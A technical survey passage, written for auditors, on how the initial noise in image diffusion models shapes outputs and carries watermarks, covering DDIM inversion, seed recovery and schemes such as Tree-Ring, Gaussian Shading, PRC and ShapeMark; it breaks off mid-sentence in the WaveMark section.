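# Initial noise in diffusion models as a hidden channel for marking, steering and attack

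## What the initial noise is and who gets to choose it

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes pictures by removing noise. The program running it starts from a block of random numbers, the initial noise, and cleans it up over a series of steps, each guided by a text prompt, until an image remains. *Golden RPG* (2026) says the dominant view since the first diffusion models has been that this block is a plain random draw, hence "informationless", and that only the network and the step-by-step procedure matter.

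More recent work shows that changing the initial noise changes the image, even when the prompt and model stay the same. In a widely used class of procedures, the noise determines everything about the image that the prompt and model leave open, so whoever chooses it has some control over the image. They can write a hidden signature into the noise (a noise watermark), activate behaviour that someone previously trained into the model (a noise trigger), or favour some kinds of image over others. Anyone who has to judge whether a generator's noise is clean needs to know how this control works and who has it.

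### How noise becomes an image

Many image models work on a compressed version of the picture, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. The first of the two parts to be trained is an autoencoder, in which an encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it, losing only detail that people barely perceive. In a typical model, a 512 × 512 colour picture, which takes 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers.

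The second is the denoising network. Training takes the latent $z_0$ of a real picture and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The network receives the mixture and estimates the noise in it. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of vectors, and cross-attention layers inside the network weigh those vectors at each position of the latent. The number $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 on a fixed schedule as the step number $t$ rises from 0 to $T$. At step $T$ almost nothing of the picture remains, and the mixture is practically a standard Gaussian draw, in which every number is independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Generation therefore starts from such a draw and works back to step 0.

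Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, gave the rule for working back that matters most here, DDIM for short. In latent notation one step is

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\left(\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\right)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

Here $z_t$ is the current latent, $c$ is the encoded prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network, with weights $\theta$, that estimates the noise in $z_t$. Many later papers write $\bar\alpha_t$ for the $\alpha_t$ used here. The bracketed expression is the current estimate of the finished latent. The last term adds back a slightly smaller amount of the estimated noise, so that $z_{t-1}$ is one step lower on the noise schedule.

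Nothing on the right-hand side is random, so the initial noise $z_T$ determines $z_{T-1}$, which determines $z_{T-2}$, and so on down to $z_0$, which the decoder turns into the image. With the same sampler settings, the noise, prompt and weights therefore fix the image. Song and colleagues found that, from the same $z_T$, 20 steps often gave an image with the same high-level features as 1,000 steps, differing only in minor detail.

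A sampler can also add fresh noise as it runs. The general rule has an extra term $\sigma_t\epsilon_t$, where $\epsilon_t$ is a new Gaussian draw, and the coefficient of the last term above shrinks to $\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}$ to compensate. A setting $\eta$ scales $\sigma_t$. The sampler is deterministic at $\eta=0$ and becomes the older stochastic procedure, DDPM, at $\eta=1$. Under DDPM the same $z_T$ leads to highly diverse images, so a party that controls only $z_T$ has much less control over the result. But a program usually computes all its draws from one random number generator, so whoever sets that generator's starting point still sets the image. Samplers are also often deterministic by default. In the DDIM pipeline of Diffusers, a widely used software library from Hugging Face, $\eta$ is 0 unless the caller changes it.

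The same seed may not reproduce a picture exactly. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the software framework that most of these programs use, warns that identical seeds may give different results across releases, across platforms, and even between a processor and a graphics card. One reason is that computers round after every addition, so the order of additions changes the sum slightly. An auditor who reruns a generation should expect a close match, and should use the same hardware and software versions when an exact match is needed.

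### Running the process backwards

Because each step is an equation, one can try to solve it for the noisier latent. Rearranging the DDIM rule gives

$$z_t=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\;z_{t-1}+\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}-\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}-\alpha_t}\right)\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

Inversion first encodes an image to get $z_0$, then applies this equation for $t=1, 2, \ldots$ until it reaches an estimate of $z_T$.

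The unknown latent $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation because the network needs it as input. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) explains that the standard workaround is to feed the network $z_{t-1}$ instead, assuming that the network's output hardly changes between neighbouring steps. The resulting error depends on the gap between the two latents, and it can become serious in models that take only a few large steps and under strong guidance by the prompt.

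Song and colleagues ran small test images to noise and back and measured the squared error per pixel value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. The error was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000. A low error shows that the recovered noise leads back to the image, but not that the generator started from that noise.

Staniszewski and colleagues compared true initial noise with noise recovered by inversion and found that the recovered noise keeps faint traces of the image. For SDXL, a model that makes 1,024-pixel images, the average of the 20 strongest correlations inside small patches was 0.036 for true noise, 0.155 for recovered noise and 0.637 for finished latents. The recovered noise also varied too little, with a standard deviation of 0.87 in smooth areas such as sky and 0.96 elsewhere, compared with 1 for true noise. Most of the error in the smooth areas built up in the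 first tenth of the inversion steps.

Inversion also loses accuracy because the encoder does not exactly undo the decoder, and because a person holding only the image usually lacks the prompt. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, invert without the prompt and reduce the encoder's error by adjusting the latent until the decoder reproduces the image. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) treats the circular equation as a fixed-point problem. *BELM* (2024) instead uses samplers with exactly reversible steps, which helps only if the image came from such a sampler. A rough estimate may well be enough to read a watermark, because a modest error changes a number's sign only if the number was close to zero.

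### From seed to noise

Nobody types in 16,384 numbers by hand. A program computes them from a seed, a single short number, by means of a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, write the whole chain in one line:

$$I=\mathcal{D}\big(\mathcal{M}_\theta(\mathrm{PRNG}(s),\,p)\big)$$

The generator PRNG turns the seed $s$ into noise, the model $\mathcal{M}_\theta$ turns the noise and the prompt $p$ into a finished latent, and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the latent into the image $I$. The noise depends on both the seed and the generator. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility* guide points out that processors and graphics cards use different generators, which is why Diffusers can draw the noise on the processor and then move it to the graphics card. A generator also has an internal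 state that advances with use, so a second image from the same generator object starts from different noise even though the seed is the same.

Choosing a seed gives far fewer options than choosing the noise directly. PyTorch's CPU generator reads only the lowest 32 bits of the seed, so it can produce at most $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) different starting blocks, and two seeds that differ by a multiple of $2^{32}$ give identical noise. Some tools draw the seed from 0 to 100,000. Mächtle and colleagues searched for the seeds behind images on the sharing site CivitAI, assuming an attacker who knows the model, its settings and how it generates noise. They recovered about 95% of the seeds, at 140 minutes per seed. They were studying prompt theft, but an auditor could use the same search. If no permitted seed reproduces an image made with known settings, the noise probably did not come from the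 stated generator. A match is weaker evidence, since the provider may have tried many seeds and kept one.

### How much the prompt leaves to the noise

The guidance scale sets how hard the prompt pulls. In the method that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the network makes two noise estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

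$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

With $w=0$ this is the ordinary prompted estimate. Larger $w$ pushes the latent further from what the model would have made without a prompt. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) instead uses a scale equal to $1+w$, where 0 means the prompt is ignored and values above 1 exaggerate its effect.

Stronger guidance increases fidelity but makes the images that different noises produce for one prompt more alike, which reduces the noise's influence without eliminating it. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), some noises fit a prompt even under weak guidance, while others drift away from it under strong guidance. Any measurement of the noise's influence therefore applies only to the guidance scale used, and a provider that changes the scale changes the result.

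### What follows the seed

The most extensive evidence on what the initial noise determines in an image comes from *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), which Xu, Zhang and Shi also presented in a short workshop version, *Secret Seeds in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They used 22,512 prompts: 20,000 detailed captions of photographs, 1,632 prompts from a public benchmark, and 880 simple phrases that pair 40 objects with 22 modifiers ("a red truck", "a wooden bench"). They ran each prompt through two models with the same 1,024 seeds, numbered 0 to 1,023, producing about 46 million images in total. The models were Stable Diffusion 2.0, with a DDIM sampler, and SDXL Turbo, which makes an image in a single step, so the seed sets only the initial noise.

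They then trained a classifier to identify the seed from the image alone, using 9,000 training images per seed. On new images, it was right 99.99% of the time for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 99.96% for SDXL Turbo. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,024 tries, or 0.1% of the time (the paper gives 0.01%, apparently by mistake). Heat maps of the regions the classifier relied on did not clearly explain how it identified the seeds.

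The classifier picked from a closed list after training on thousands of examples of each entry. The result shows that a provider that reuses noise leaves a trace in its images that an outsider can learn to detect without a key or inversion. The experiment did not test whether an outsider could distinguish a single, deliberately chosen noise from one drawn at random.

Some of the seed's effects are visible in the image. Certain seeds gave greyscale pictures in Stable Diffusion 2.0 across many prompts, and others gave a white sky along the top in SDXL Turbo. Images from seed 0 sometimes had a thick dark border down the left side. In inpainting, where the model fills in a masked part of a photograph, some seeds tended to insert unwanted lettering. With the same seed, an object's position, size and depth in the scene stayed much the same when only the adjective in the prompt changed.

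Image quality also varied with the seed. The usual measure is FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The best seed for Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97, and the ranking largely carried over to a second set of 10,000 prompts. Drawing only from the 65 best seeds improved FID by less than this range suggests, from 19.33 to 19.05. Even the best single seed did worse than a random mixture of seeds, presumably because reusing one noise makes the images too similar.

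The study's conclusion that later noise hardly matters has weaker support. The researchers switched seeds midway through generation and saw no visible change, but they used a DDIM sampler, which by default adds no noise during generation, so the new seed may have had nothing to change.

Both models are now old. *Beyond Code and Pixels* (2026) shows slide layouts from a current model, Z-Image-Turbo, in which changing only the seed alters grouping, balance and the use of empty space. This is consistent with the earlier results, though it is an illustration rather than a measurement.

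The influence is also uneven within a single block of noise. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an experiment on a small face model with a deterministic sampler. Strengthening the noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most had a marked effect on the faces, while strengthening it along the 200 directions of least variation caused almost no visible change. A pattern placed in those low-variation directions would hardly change the image, but it would presumably also be harder to recover from it.

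### The shape of ordinary noise

To recognise odd noise one needs to know what ordinary noise looks like, and in 16,384 dimensions it is surprisingly regular. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the numbers in the block, with $n=16{,}384$. Each square $z_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2 (the fourth power of a standard Gaussian averages 3, and $3-1=2$). The squares are independent, so for the squared length

$$\|z\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i^2,\qquad \text{mean}=n=16{,}384,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{2n}\approx 181$$

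The spread is about 1.1% of the mean. Nearly every draw has a length within a unit or two of 128, so ordinary noise lies in a thin shell around the origin. The all-zero block has the highest probability density, but no one will ever draw anything near it.

Crude tampering is easy to detect from the noise's squared length. Averaging two independent noises gives a squared length near 8,192, about 45 standard deviations too low. Scaling every number up by 2% adds about 660, or 3.7 standard deviations, which is usually enough to detect from a single block. Scaling by 1% adds 1.8 standard deviations and takes several blocks to detect.

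The cosine of the angle between two independent random draws of the noise averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/128, so the two are almost always nearly perpendicular. About 8,192 of the numbers in a block, or half, are positive, with a standard deviation of 64. The signs of two independent draws also agree in about half of all places, with the same standard deviation.

These figures have two limits as a test. The squared length ignores signs, so someone can draw ordinary noise, keep the sizes of the numbers, and choose all 16,384 signs without changing the length. The figures also describe the noise that went in, which an outsider rarely has. SDXL uses 65,536 numbers per image. If the noise recovered from an image averages around zero and has a standard deviation of 0.96, the best that Staniszewski and colleagues measured, its squared length falls short by about 14 standard deviations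 even without tampering. Recovered noise therefore needs to be compared with noise recovered from untampered images rather than with a textbook Gaussian.

### Who can set the noise

Four parties have a hand in the chain from seed to picture.

| Party | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, who runs the model | The noise, the seed, the sampler and its settings, and which of several images to deliver | What a given noise turns into, as long as weights, prompt and settings stay the same |
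| User | The prompt and sometimes the seed; on their own machine, everything the provider can | On a hosted service, the rule that turns a seed into noise, or noise the service draws itself |
| Author of the random number software | The noise behind every seed, for everyone who runs the software | The prompt and the weights |
| Supplier of the weights | What each noise turns into | Which noise somebody else's program draws |

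The provider has the widest choice of initial noise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) divides the research on good noise into two approaches, and a provider could use either for other aims. Noise selection draws many ordinary noises and keeps the favourable ones. Noise optimization adjusts a noise step by step to raise some score. Selection is harder to detect from one block because each noise it keeps could have come from an honest draw.

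Whoever writes the random number generator has less control than whoever writes the surrounding image program. The generator receives a seed and a size but not the prompt, so a compromised generator can repeat or mark noise but cannot by itself fit the noise to a particular request. The image program handles both the noise and the prompt, so the person who writes it can match one to the other.

Suppliers of weights never handle the noise used in generation, but they can train a model to respond to patterns in it. Deng, Ye and Guo (2026) tested this in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* by training small models on noise from structured number streams. To isolate the effect, they replaced the pictures with random values, for which the lowest achievable error under truly random noise is about 0.184. When models trained on a structured stream were tested on the same stream, their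 error could fall below that figure, but it rose above it on ordinary noise. Shuffling the stream, which keeps the values but destroys their order, removed most of the advantage. Image models trained this way also produced better pictures when the initial noise came from the stream used in training.

The control condition matters as much to an auditor, because models trained on ordinary noise stayed near 0.184 on every stream. Structure in the noise brought no such gain unless the model had been trained to respond to it. These were small networks trained on handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, and a large text-to-image model might behave differently. Still, it seems fairly clear that the supplier can train the response into the model, but another party, possibly an accomplice, has to deliver the noise that triggers it.

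### Three meanings of "undetectable"

Developers use "undetectable" in at least three senses when describing hidden patterns in noise, and switching between these senses causes a lot of confusion.

In the weakest form of hiding, people can't see the pattern and the image looks normal. This is easy to achieve because a pattern in the initial noise becomes part of the image's composition rather than a blemish on top of it. It gives no protection against detection by a computer.

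A stronger claim is that the noise or the images pass some stated statistical test, such as the length check above or a classifier trained on marked and unmarked images. The strength of this claim depends on the test. Suppose a provider picks one set of 16,384 signs at random, keeps it secret, and uses it for every image with freshly drawn sizes. Any single block is then exactly Gaussian to an outsider, so no test of one image can detect the mark. Comparing two blocks reveals it, because their signs agree everywhere instead of in about half the places. Gunn and colleagues raise essentially this objection to an earlier watermark whose proof covered only single images.

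The strongest sense comes from cryptography. Gunn and colleagues call a watermark undetectable if no efficient test without the key can tell the marking generator from the plain one, even when the tester may send many prompts and choose each in the light of earlier answers. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, the size of the noise. For every such test $\mathcal{A}$, the difference

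$$\Big|\Pr[\mathcal{A}\text{ reports a mark}\mid\text{marking generator}]-\Pr[\mathcal{A}\text{ reports a mark}\mid\text{plain generator}]\Big|$$

must shrink faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$.

It is enough to prove that no one can feasibly tell marked noise from plain noise, because the same then holds for the images. Generating an image from noise is an efficient computation, so anyone who could tell marked images from plain ones could also tell marked noise from plain noise by running the generator on it and applying the image test to the result. The same reasoning covers every efficiently computable measure of image quality or variety.

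The guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions and describes what happens as $n$ grows, whereas a real model has one fixed size. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not strictly meet the parameter bounds their proof requires, and they advise against using the scheme where undetectability is critical. An auditor who sees "undetectable" in a developer's documentation should therefore ask for the parameters as well as the theorem.

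## How to write a mark or message into the noise and read it back

Noise watermarks differ mainly in how the provider builds the noise and otherwise follow much the same procedure. The provider uses a secret key to compute a block of noise, and the model turns it into an image as usual, without retraining the model or altering the image afterward. To check an image, someone with the key and the model inverts the image to estimate its initial noise, usually using an empty prompt. They then compare this estimate with the noise expected from the key.

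The comparison gives a score, and the detector reports a mark when the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked images that pass by chance. A stricter threshold lowers that rate but misses more marked images, especially after compression, cropping or blurring. Widening the gap between the scores of marked and unmarked images makes both errors less common, but it usually reduces image quality, variety or secrecy.

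### Tree-Ring: fixed values in the broad waves

The Fourier transform rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole grid to fine ripples. Each wave's height and position are stored as one complex number, and these numbers are usually arranged with the broad waves at the centre. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) draw ordinary noise, transform it, overwrite the values inside a circle around the centre with a secret pattern, and transform the result back. Their circle has a radius of 10, so it covers about 314 of the 4,096 values in a 64 × 64 channel.

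Wen and colleagues tried three patterns. A circle of zeros survives rotation, shifting and cropping, but looks nothing like Gaussian noise. Independent Gaussian values look natural but do not survive rotation. The third pattern, which gives the method its name, uses concentric rings with one Gaussian value per ring. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform, so each ring maps onto itself. They found that the rings still help when someone rotates the finished picture rather than the noise.

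The detector inverts the image, transforms the estimated noise $\hat z_T$ and measures its average distance from the key:

$$d=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\big|k_i-\mathcal F(\hat z_T)_i\big|$$

Here $M$ is the set of positions inside the circle, $k_i$ is the key's value at position $i$, and $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform. A small distance indicates a mark.

A provider can set the threshold by measuring $d$ on known marked and unmarked images. Wen and colleagues also derive a p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would match the key this closely. They assume that noise recovered from an unmarked image is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, which they estimate from the image. The sum of squared distances divided by $\sigma^2$ then follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which gives the p-value. Recovered noise is not quite Gaussian, so the p-value is approximate, and a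 provider that needs a firm false positive rate should also measure that rate directly.

In tests on 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images from Stable Diffusion 2, the ring pattern separated the two groups perfectly before any editing. The AUC is the probability that a random marked image scores higher than a random unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over untouched images and six kinds of edit, the ring pattern's AUC was 0.975, but at a false positive rate of 1% the detector found only 69% of the marked images.

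The claim about rotation is less well supported. After a 75-degree rotation, Wen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.994 for zeros, 0.935 for rings and 0.486 for independent values. *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) closely reproduced the ring results on untouched and blurred images but got 0.463 under rotation, no better than guessing. Moving the mark to other channels and changing the model version and sampler did not help.

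Tree-Ring also makes every image under one key share the same broad waves. Wen and colleagues found that the rings reduced quality slightly, with an FID of 25.93 against 25.29 without a mark. Gunn and colleagues found a larger loss on a set of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, with an FID of 68.7 against 63.5. The mark carries no message, and Wen and colleagues left open whether each user could have a separate key. According to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), a follow-up, RingID, showed that the detector struggles to tell keys apart, so few keys are usable.

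### Gaussian Shading: one keyed region of the noise

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, put a 256-bit message into the signs of the noise. Their program copies each bit to 64 places, which fills all 16,384 positions of the latent. It then combines the copies with a keystream, a long run of random-looking bits that a standard cipher, ChaCha20, computes from the key. Where the keystream has a 1, the message bit flips. The result $m_i$ at each position chooses which half of the bell curve the noise comes from:

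$$z_i=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{u_i+m_i}{2}\right)$$

Here $u_i$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The noise value is negative if $m_i=0$ and positive if $m_i=1$. To an outsider, $m_i$ looks like a coin toss, so a single block of this noise looks exactly like an ordinary draw.

To read the message, the detector reverses the steps. It inverts the image, takes the signs, removes the keystream and decides each bit by a majority vote over its 64 copies. If 40% of the signs are flipped at random, the vote still gives the right bit about 95% of the time. This agrees with an experiment in which Yang and colleagues flipped signs on purpose and could read the message reliably up to roughly that rate.

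The false positive rate follows from coin tossing. For an unmarked image, removing the keystream leaves random bits, so each of the 256 message bits matches with probability one half. The chance of at least $\tau$ matches is

$$\frac{1}{2^{256}}\sum_{i=\tau}^{256}\binom{256}{i}$$

To keep the chance of a false match below one in a million, the detector must require 167 matching bits. If it compares the image with the messages of a million users, any of them could match by chance, so keeping the same overall rate requires 184. Yang and colleagues checked the formula on 50,000 photographs and found close agreement. They also report detection at a false-match rate of $10^{-13}$, which is too low for a sample of that size to confirm. That rate depends on the assumption that the bits are independent, which the cipher makes reasonable.

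In a simulated tracing test, a thousand users made ten images each, and the detector had to pick the right user from a million registered ones. It was almost always right under seven of nine kinds of distortion. Its lowest accuracy was 95.5%, after a strong change in brightness.

This design makes images less varied if the provider reuses the key and message, because every image then starts from the same pattern of 16,384 signs. Yang and colleagues report no loss of quality, with an FID of 25.20 against 25.23 for unmarked images, but Gunn and colleagues say the public code appears to draw a new key for every image in that test. When Gunn's group kept one key, as a real provider would, the average perceptual difference (LPIPS) between images made from the same prompt fell from 0.757 to 0.650. In their sample pictures of a rose in ice, the flower always appeared in the same place.

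A fresh keystream for every image would fix this, but the detector would then need to identify which keystream to remove. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) encodes a 32-bit seed in the noise alongside the message, presumably so that the detector can identify the keystream from the image itself. It encodes the seed with a pseudorandom code, which can also carry the whole watermark.

### Parity checks from scratch

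*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced a way to give every image a different pattern of signs with the same hidden structure, a set of parity checks.

A parity check requires an even number of 1s at a few positions in a string of bits. For example, if a check covers positions 5, 90 and 4,000, the bits 1, 0, 1 at those positions pass and 1, 1, 1 fail. If 0 stands for a plus sign and 1 for a minus sign, the check passes when the product of the three signs is positive.

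A random string passes any one check half the time, so a single pass is little evidence of a mark, but a string that passes most of several thousand checks is almost certainly not random. Someone who doesn't know which positions each check combines sees only a string with about as many 0s as 1s and no pattern.

To make a key, the program of Gunn and colleagues starts with a small set of positions whose bits are random combinations of the encoder's input. It defines each remaining position from two earlier ones chosen at random. The new bit is 1 if exactly one of those two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each definition is a three-term parity check. The program then shuffles all the positions so that their order reveals nothing. For a 512-bit message in a latent of 16,384 numbers, with a false positive rate of 1%, the published formulas give nearly 15,800 checks.

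The encoder can then produce any number of strings from fresh random bits. It also flips about 1.8% of the output bits at random, because without those errors an outsider with enough strings could work out the structure by ordinary linear algebra.

The checks are sparse, meaning that each covers only a few positions, because inversion gets some signs wrong. One wrong sign makes a check fail, two wrong signs cancel out, and a check that covers many positions will nearly always contain some errors. Suppose each sign arrives flipped with probability $p$, independently of the others. Counting a correct sign as $+1$ and a flipped one as $-1$, the average is $1-2p$. For $t$ signs the average of the product is $(1-2p)^t$, so

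$$\Pr[\text{check holds}]=\frac{1+(1-2p)^t}{2}$$

If the error rate, including the deliberate flips, is $p=7.4\%$, a three-term check holds with probability $(1+(1-2p)^3)/2=(1+0.852^3)/2=0.81$, against 0.5 for unrelated noise. Out of 200 checks, about 162 hold in a marked image and about 100 in an unmarked one. Treating the checks as independent gives the unmarked count a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200}/2\approx7.1$, so the marked count is nearly nine standard deviations above chance.

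With seven terms per check, the probability that a check holds falls to 0.66, so about 133 checks hold, 4.6 standard deviations above chance. In general, the expected number that hold among $r$ checks of $t$ terms each is $\sqrt r\,(1-2p)^t$ standard deviations above chance, so errors weaken long checks much more than short ones. The table uses 15,700 checks to represent the full scheme.

| Signs flipped | Terms per check | Chance that a check holds | Gap with 200 checks | Gap with 15,700 checks |
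|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 3 | 0.81 | 8.7 | 77 |
| 7.4% | 7 | 0.66 | 4.6 | 41 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.61 | 3.1 | 27 |
| 20% | 7 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

Checks with seven terms work on a lightly damaged image. After heavy editing, they leave almost no signal to detect, while three-term checks still give a clear result.

Checks with more terms are harder for an outsider to find. Gunn and colleagues describe a search that takes about $n^{t-1}$ steps for checks of $t$ terms on a latent of $n$ numbers. That is about 270 million steps for three terms, which an ordinary computer can do, and about $2^{84}$ for seven. They used three terms in most of their tests because shorter checks are more robust, and suggest seven for cryptographic secrecy. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) has since estimated how much computation attacks on such codes take at specific parameter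 settings.

### The PRC watermark: coded signs, free sizes

The watermark of Gunn and colleagues, named PRC after the pseudorandom code, applies these strings directly to the noise. For each image the program draws a new string of signs $c_i$ from the code and an ordinary Gaussian block $y_i$, and combines them:

$$z_i=c_i\,|y_i|$$

The code determines the signs of the noise values but does not constrain their sizes. In ordinary Gaussian noise, the signs are random and independent of the sizes, so the coded noise looks ordinary to anyone who cannot tell its signs from random ones. This holds even across many images, unlike in Gaussian Shading with a fixed key and message.

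Counting the checks that hold would be enough to detect the mark, but the actual detector does better by trusting large numbers more than small ones, whose signs are less reliable. It replaces each recovered number $\hat z_i$ with an expected sign between $-1$ and $1$:

$$s_i=(1-2\eta)\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\hat z_i}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2(1+\sigma^2)}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the assumed size of the inversion error, $\eta$ is the share of deliberate flips, and erf is a standard S-shaped function. The detector multiplies the values that belong to a check $w$ to get $\hat s_w$. Then $(1+\hat s_w)/2$ is the estimated probability that the check held in the original noise. The detector reports a mark if

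$$\sum_w\log\frac{1+\hat s_w}{2}\;\ge\;\frac12\sum_w\log\frac{1-\hat s_w^2}{4}+\sqrt{C\log\frac1F},\qquad C=\frac12\sum_w\log^2\frac{1+\hat s_w}{1-\hat s_w}$$

The first term on the right is the average score of an unrelated image, and the second is a safety margin. $F$ is the highest false positive rate that the provider will accept.

Gunn and colleagues prove that the rate never exceeds $F$. The key includes another random string, a pad, that flips a fixed set of signs in every block, and the detector undoes those flips before it multiplies. For any image made without knowledge of the key, the pad makes the result of each check an independent fair coin toss. A standard inequality for sums of independent terms then gives the bound. Unlike Tree-Ring's p-value, this proof does not assume that recovered noise is Gaussian.

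PRC gives up some robustness in return. At a false positive rate of 1%, Gunn and colleagues detected all the unaltered marked images and 94% of those they had compressed to JPEG quality 20, which visibly blurs a picture. Other teams, using stricter thresholds and different inversion methods, report considerably lower rates for PRC than for Gaussian Shading. Gaussian Shading withstands many errors because each sign directly repeats a message bit and the decoder takes a vote over 64 copies, while PRC's parity checks can use a sign only in combination with others.

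### How much the noise can hold

The encoder sends a message by putting it among the code's input bits. Reading the message is harder than detecting a mark. The decoder uses belief propagation, which starts from the expected signs and repeatedly adjusts the estimate of each bit to agree better with the checks that contain it. The decoder accepts the result only if a few test bits match the values fixed in the key, which again keeps the false positive rate below $F$.

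Gunn and colleagues could read 512 bits about as robustly as they could detect the mark. On untouched images, they could read up to about 2,500 bits. They suggest encoding user identities, timestamps, digital signatures and model specifications.

For the first two, 512 bits is plenty. A 33-bit number can give everyone on Earth a separate ID, and a 32-bit number can record the time to the second for more than a century, so the two together take 65 bits. 512 bits can hold 64 characters of plain text, and 2,500 bits can hold about 312.

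In Gaussian Shading, Yang and colleagues found that reliability falls as the message grows. They kept the latent the same size, so a longer message left room for fewer copies. After distortion, an average of 97.2% of the bits were read correctly with a 256-bit message, 87.7% with 1,024 bits and 73.0% with 4,096 bits. An average of 97.2% is enough to pick out one account among a million, because the detector needs only the closest match, but it is not enough for a message in which every bit must be correct.

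### Designs from 2026

*Gaussian Shannon* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) is designed to embed a mark that anyone with the key and the model can read exactly, without a database. The paper's example is a licence that states who granted it, to whom, when, and for which uses. An error-correcting code expands the 256-bit message to 1,024 bits, and the program writes 16 copies into the signs of the noise values, scrambled with a key. To read the message, the decoder tries to repair each copy separately. If none passes all the parity checks, it combines the copies by vote and tries again.

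In the team's tests, the decoder recovered all 256 bits from about 97% of distorted images, compared with 38% to 40% for Gaussian Shading and 83% to 86% for PRC. The parity checks here only correct errors, so secrecy depends on the scrambling key. If a provider reuses that key for the same licence, the sign pattern repeats, as it does in Gaussian Shading.

*ShapeMark* (Qian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) hides the message in the arrangement of the numbers rather than in their signs. The program computes Gaussian noise from the key, sorts the numbers by size into four classes, and divides each class into 64 blocks of 64 numbers. It then forms 64 groups, each with one block from every class, and encodes the message in the order of the blocks within each group. It uses 16 of the 24 possible orders, so each group holds four bits and all the groups together hold 256. Inversion may get many single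 numbers wrong, but it is much less likely to confuse a whole block of large numbers with a block of small ones.

A second shuffle moves the blocks around the latent differently for each image, so that the same message does not always produce the same layout. To undo this shuffle, the detector needs the image's public number, which the provider keeps in a log or provenance record. Without that record, the message is harder to read.

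Qian and colleagues compared the designs on 500 images each, under nine kinds of distortion, at a false positive rate of one in a million. In the last column, a higher score means more varied images.

| Design | Marked images found | Bits read correctly | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | – | – | 0.709 |
| Tree-Ring | 89.8% | – | 0.694 |
| Gaussian Shading | 99.3% | 97.6% | 0.632 |
| PRC | 58.0% | 77.6% | 0.726 |
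| ShapeMark | 99.9% | 98.7% | 0.734 |

This comparison probably makes PRC look weaker than it is. Qian and colleagues inverted with only ten steps, and PRC lost 9% of its bits even on untouched images. Zhang and colleagues used 50 steps, lost none on untouched images, and detected the mark in 83% to 86% of distorted images at the same false positive rate. Gaussian Shading still did better in both tests, so its advantage in robustness seems real. Variety scores above 0.709 should not count for much, since a mark can hardly make noise more random than an ordinary random draw.

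ShapeMark's false positive rate is also an estimate rather than a proven bound. Ten thousand unmarked images are too few to measure a one-in-a-million rate directly, so the team fitted a curve to the highest scores and extended it. Because the key fixes the original block, all noise made with one key contains the same 16,384 values in a different order. An auditor who obtained two such blocks could sort the values in each and see that they match.

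With a larger message of 2,048 bits, ShapeMark still read about 85% of the bits correctly after distortion. If the errors are independent, an ideal error-correcting code could carry at most about 800 bits reliably at that error rate. This is still more than the 512 bits that Gunn and colleagues report for edited images, so the limit for a robust message may well be higher than their figure suggests.

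Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WaveMark*, aimed at surviving deliberate removal. They use a wavelet transform, which splits the noise into patterns that have both a size and a place. From it the program takes 1,984 small sets of four numbers and writes each of the 64 message bits into 31 of them. Let $c$ be one such set and $a$ a secret direction whose four entries are each $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. The program measures how far $c$ extends along $a$, as $s=a\cdot c$, and replaces the set with

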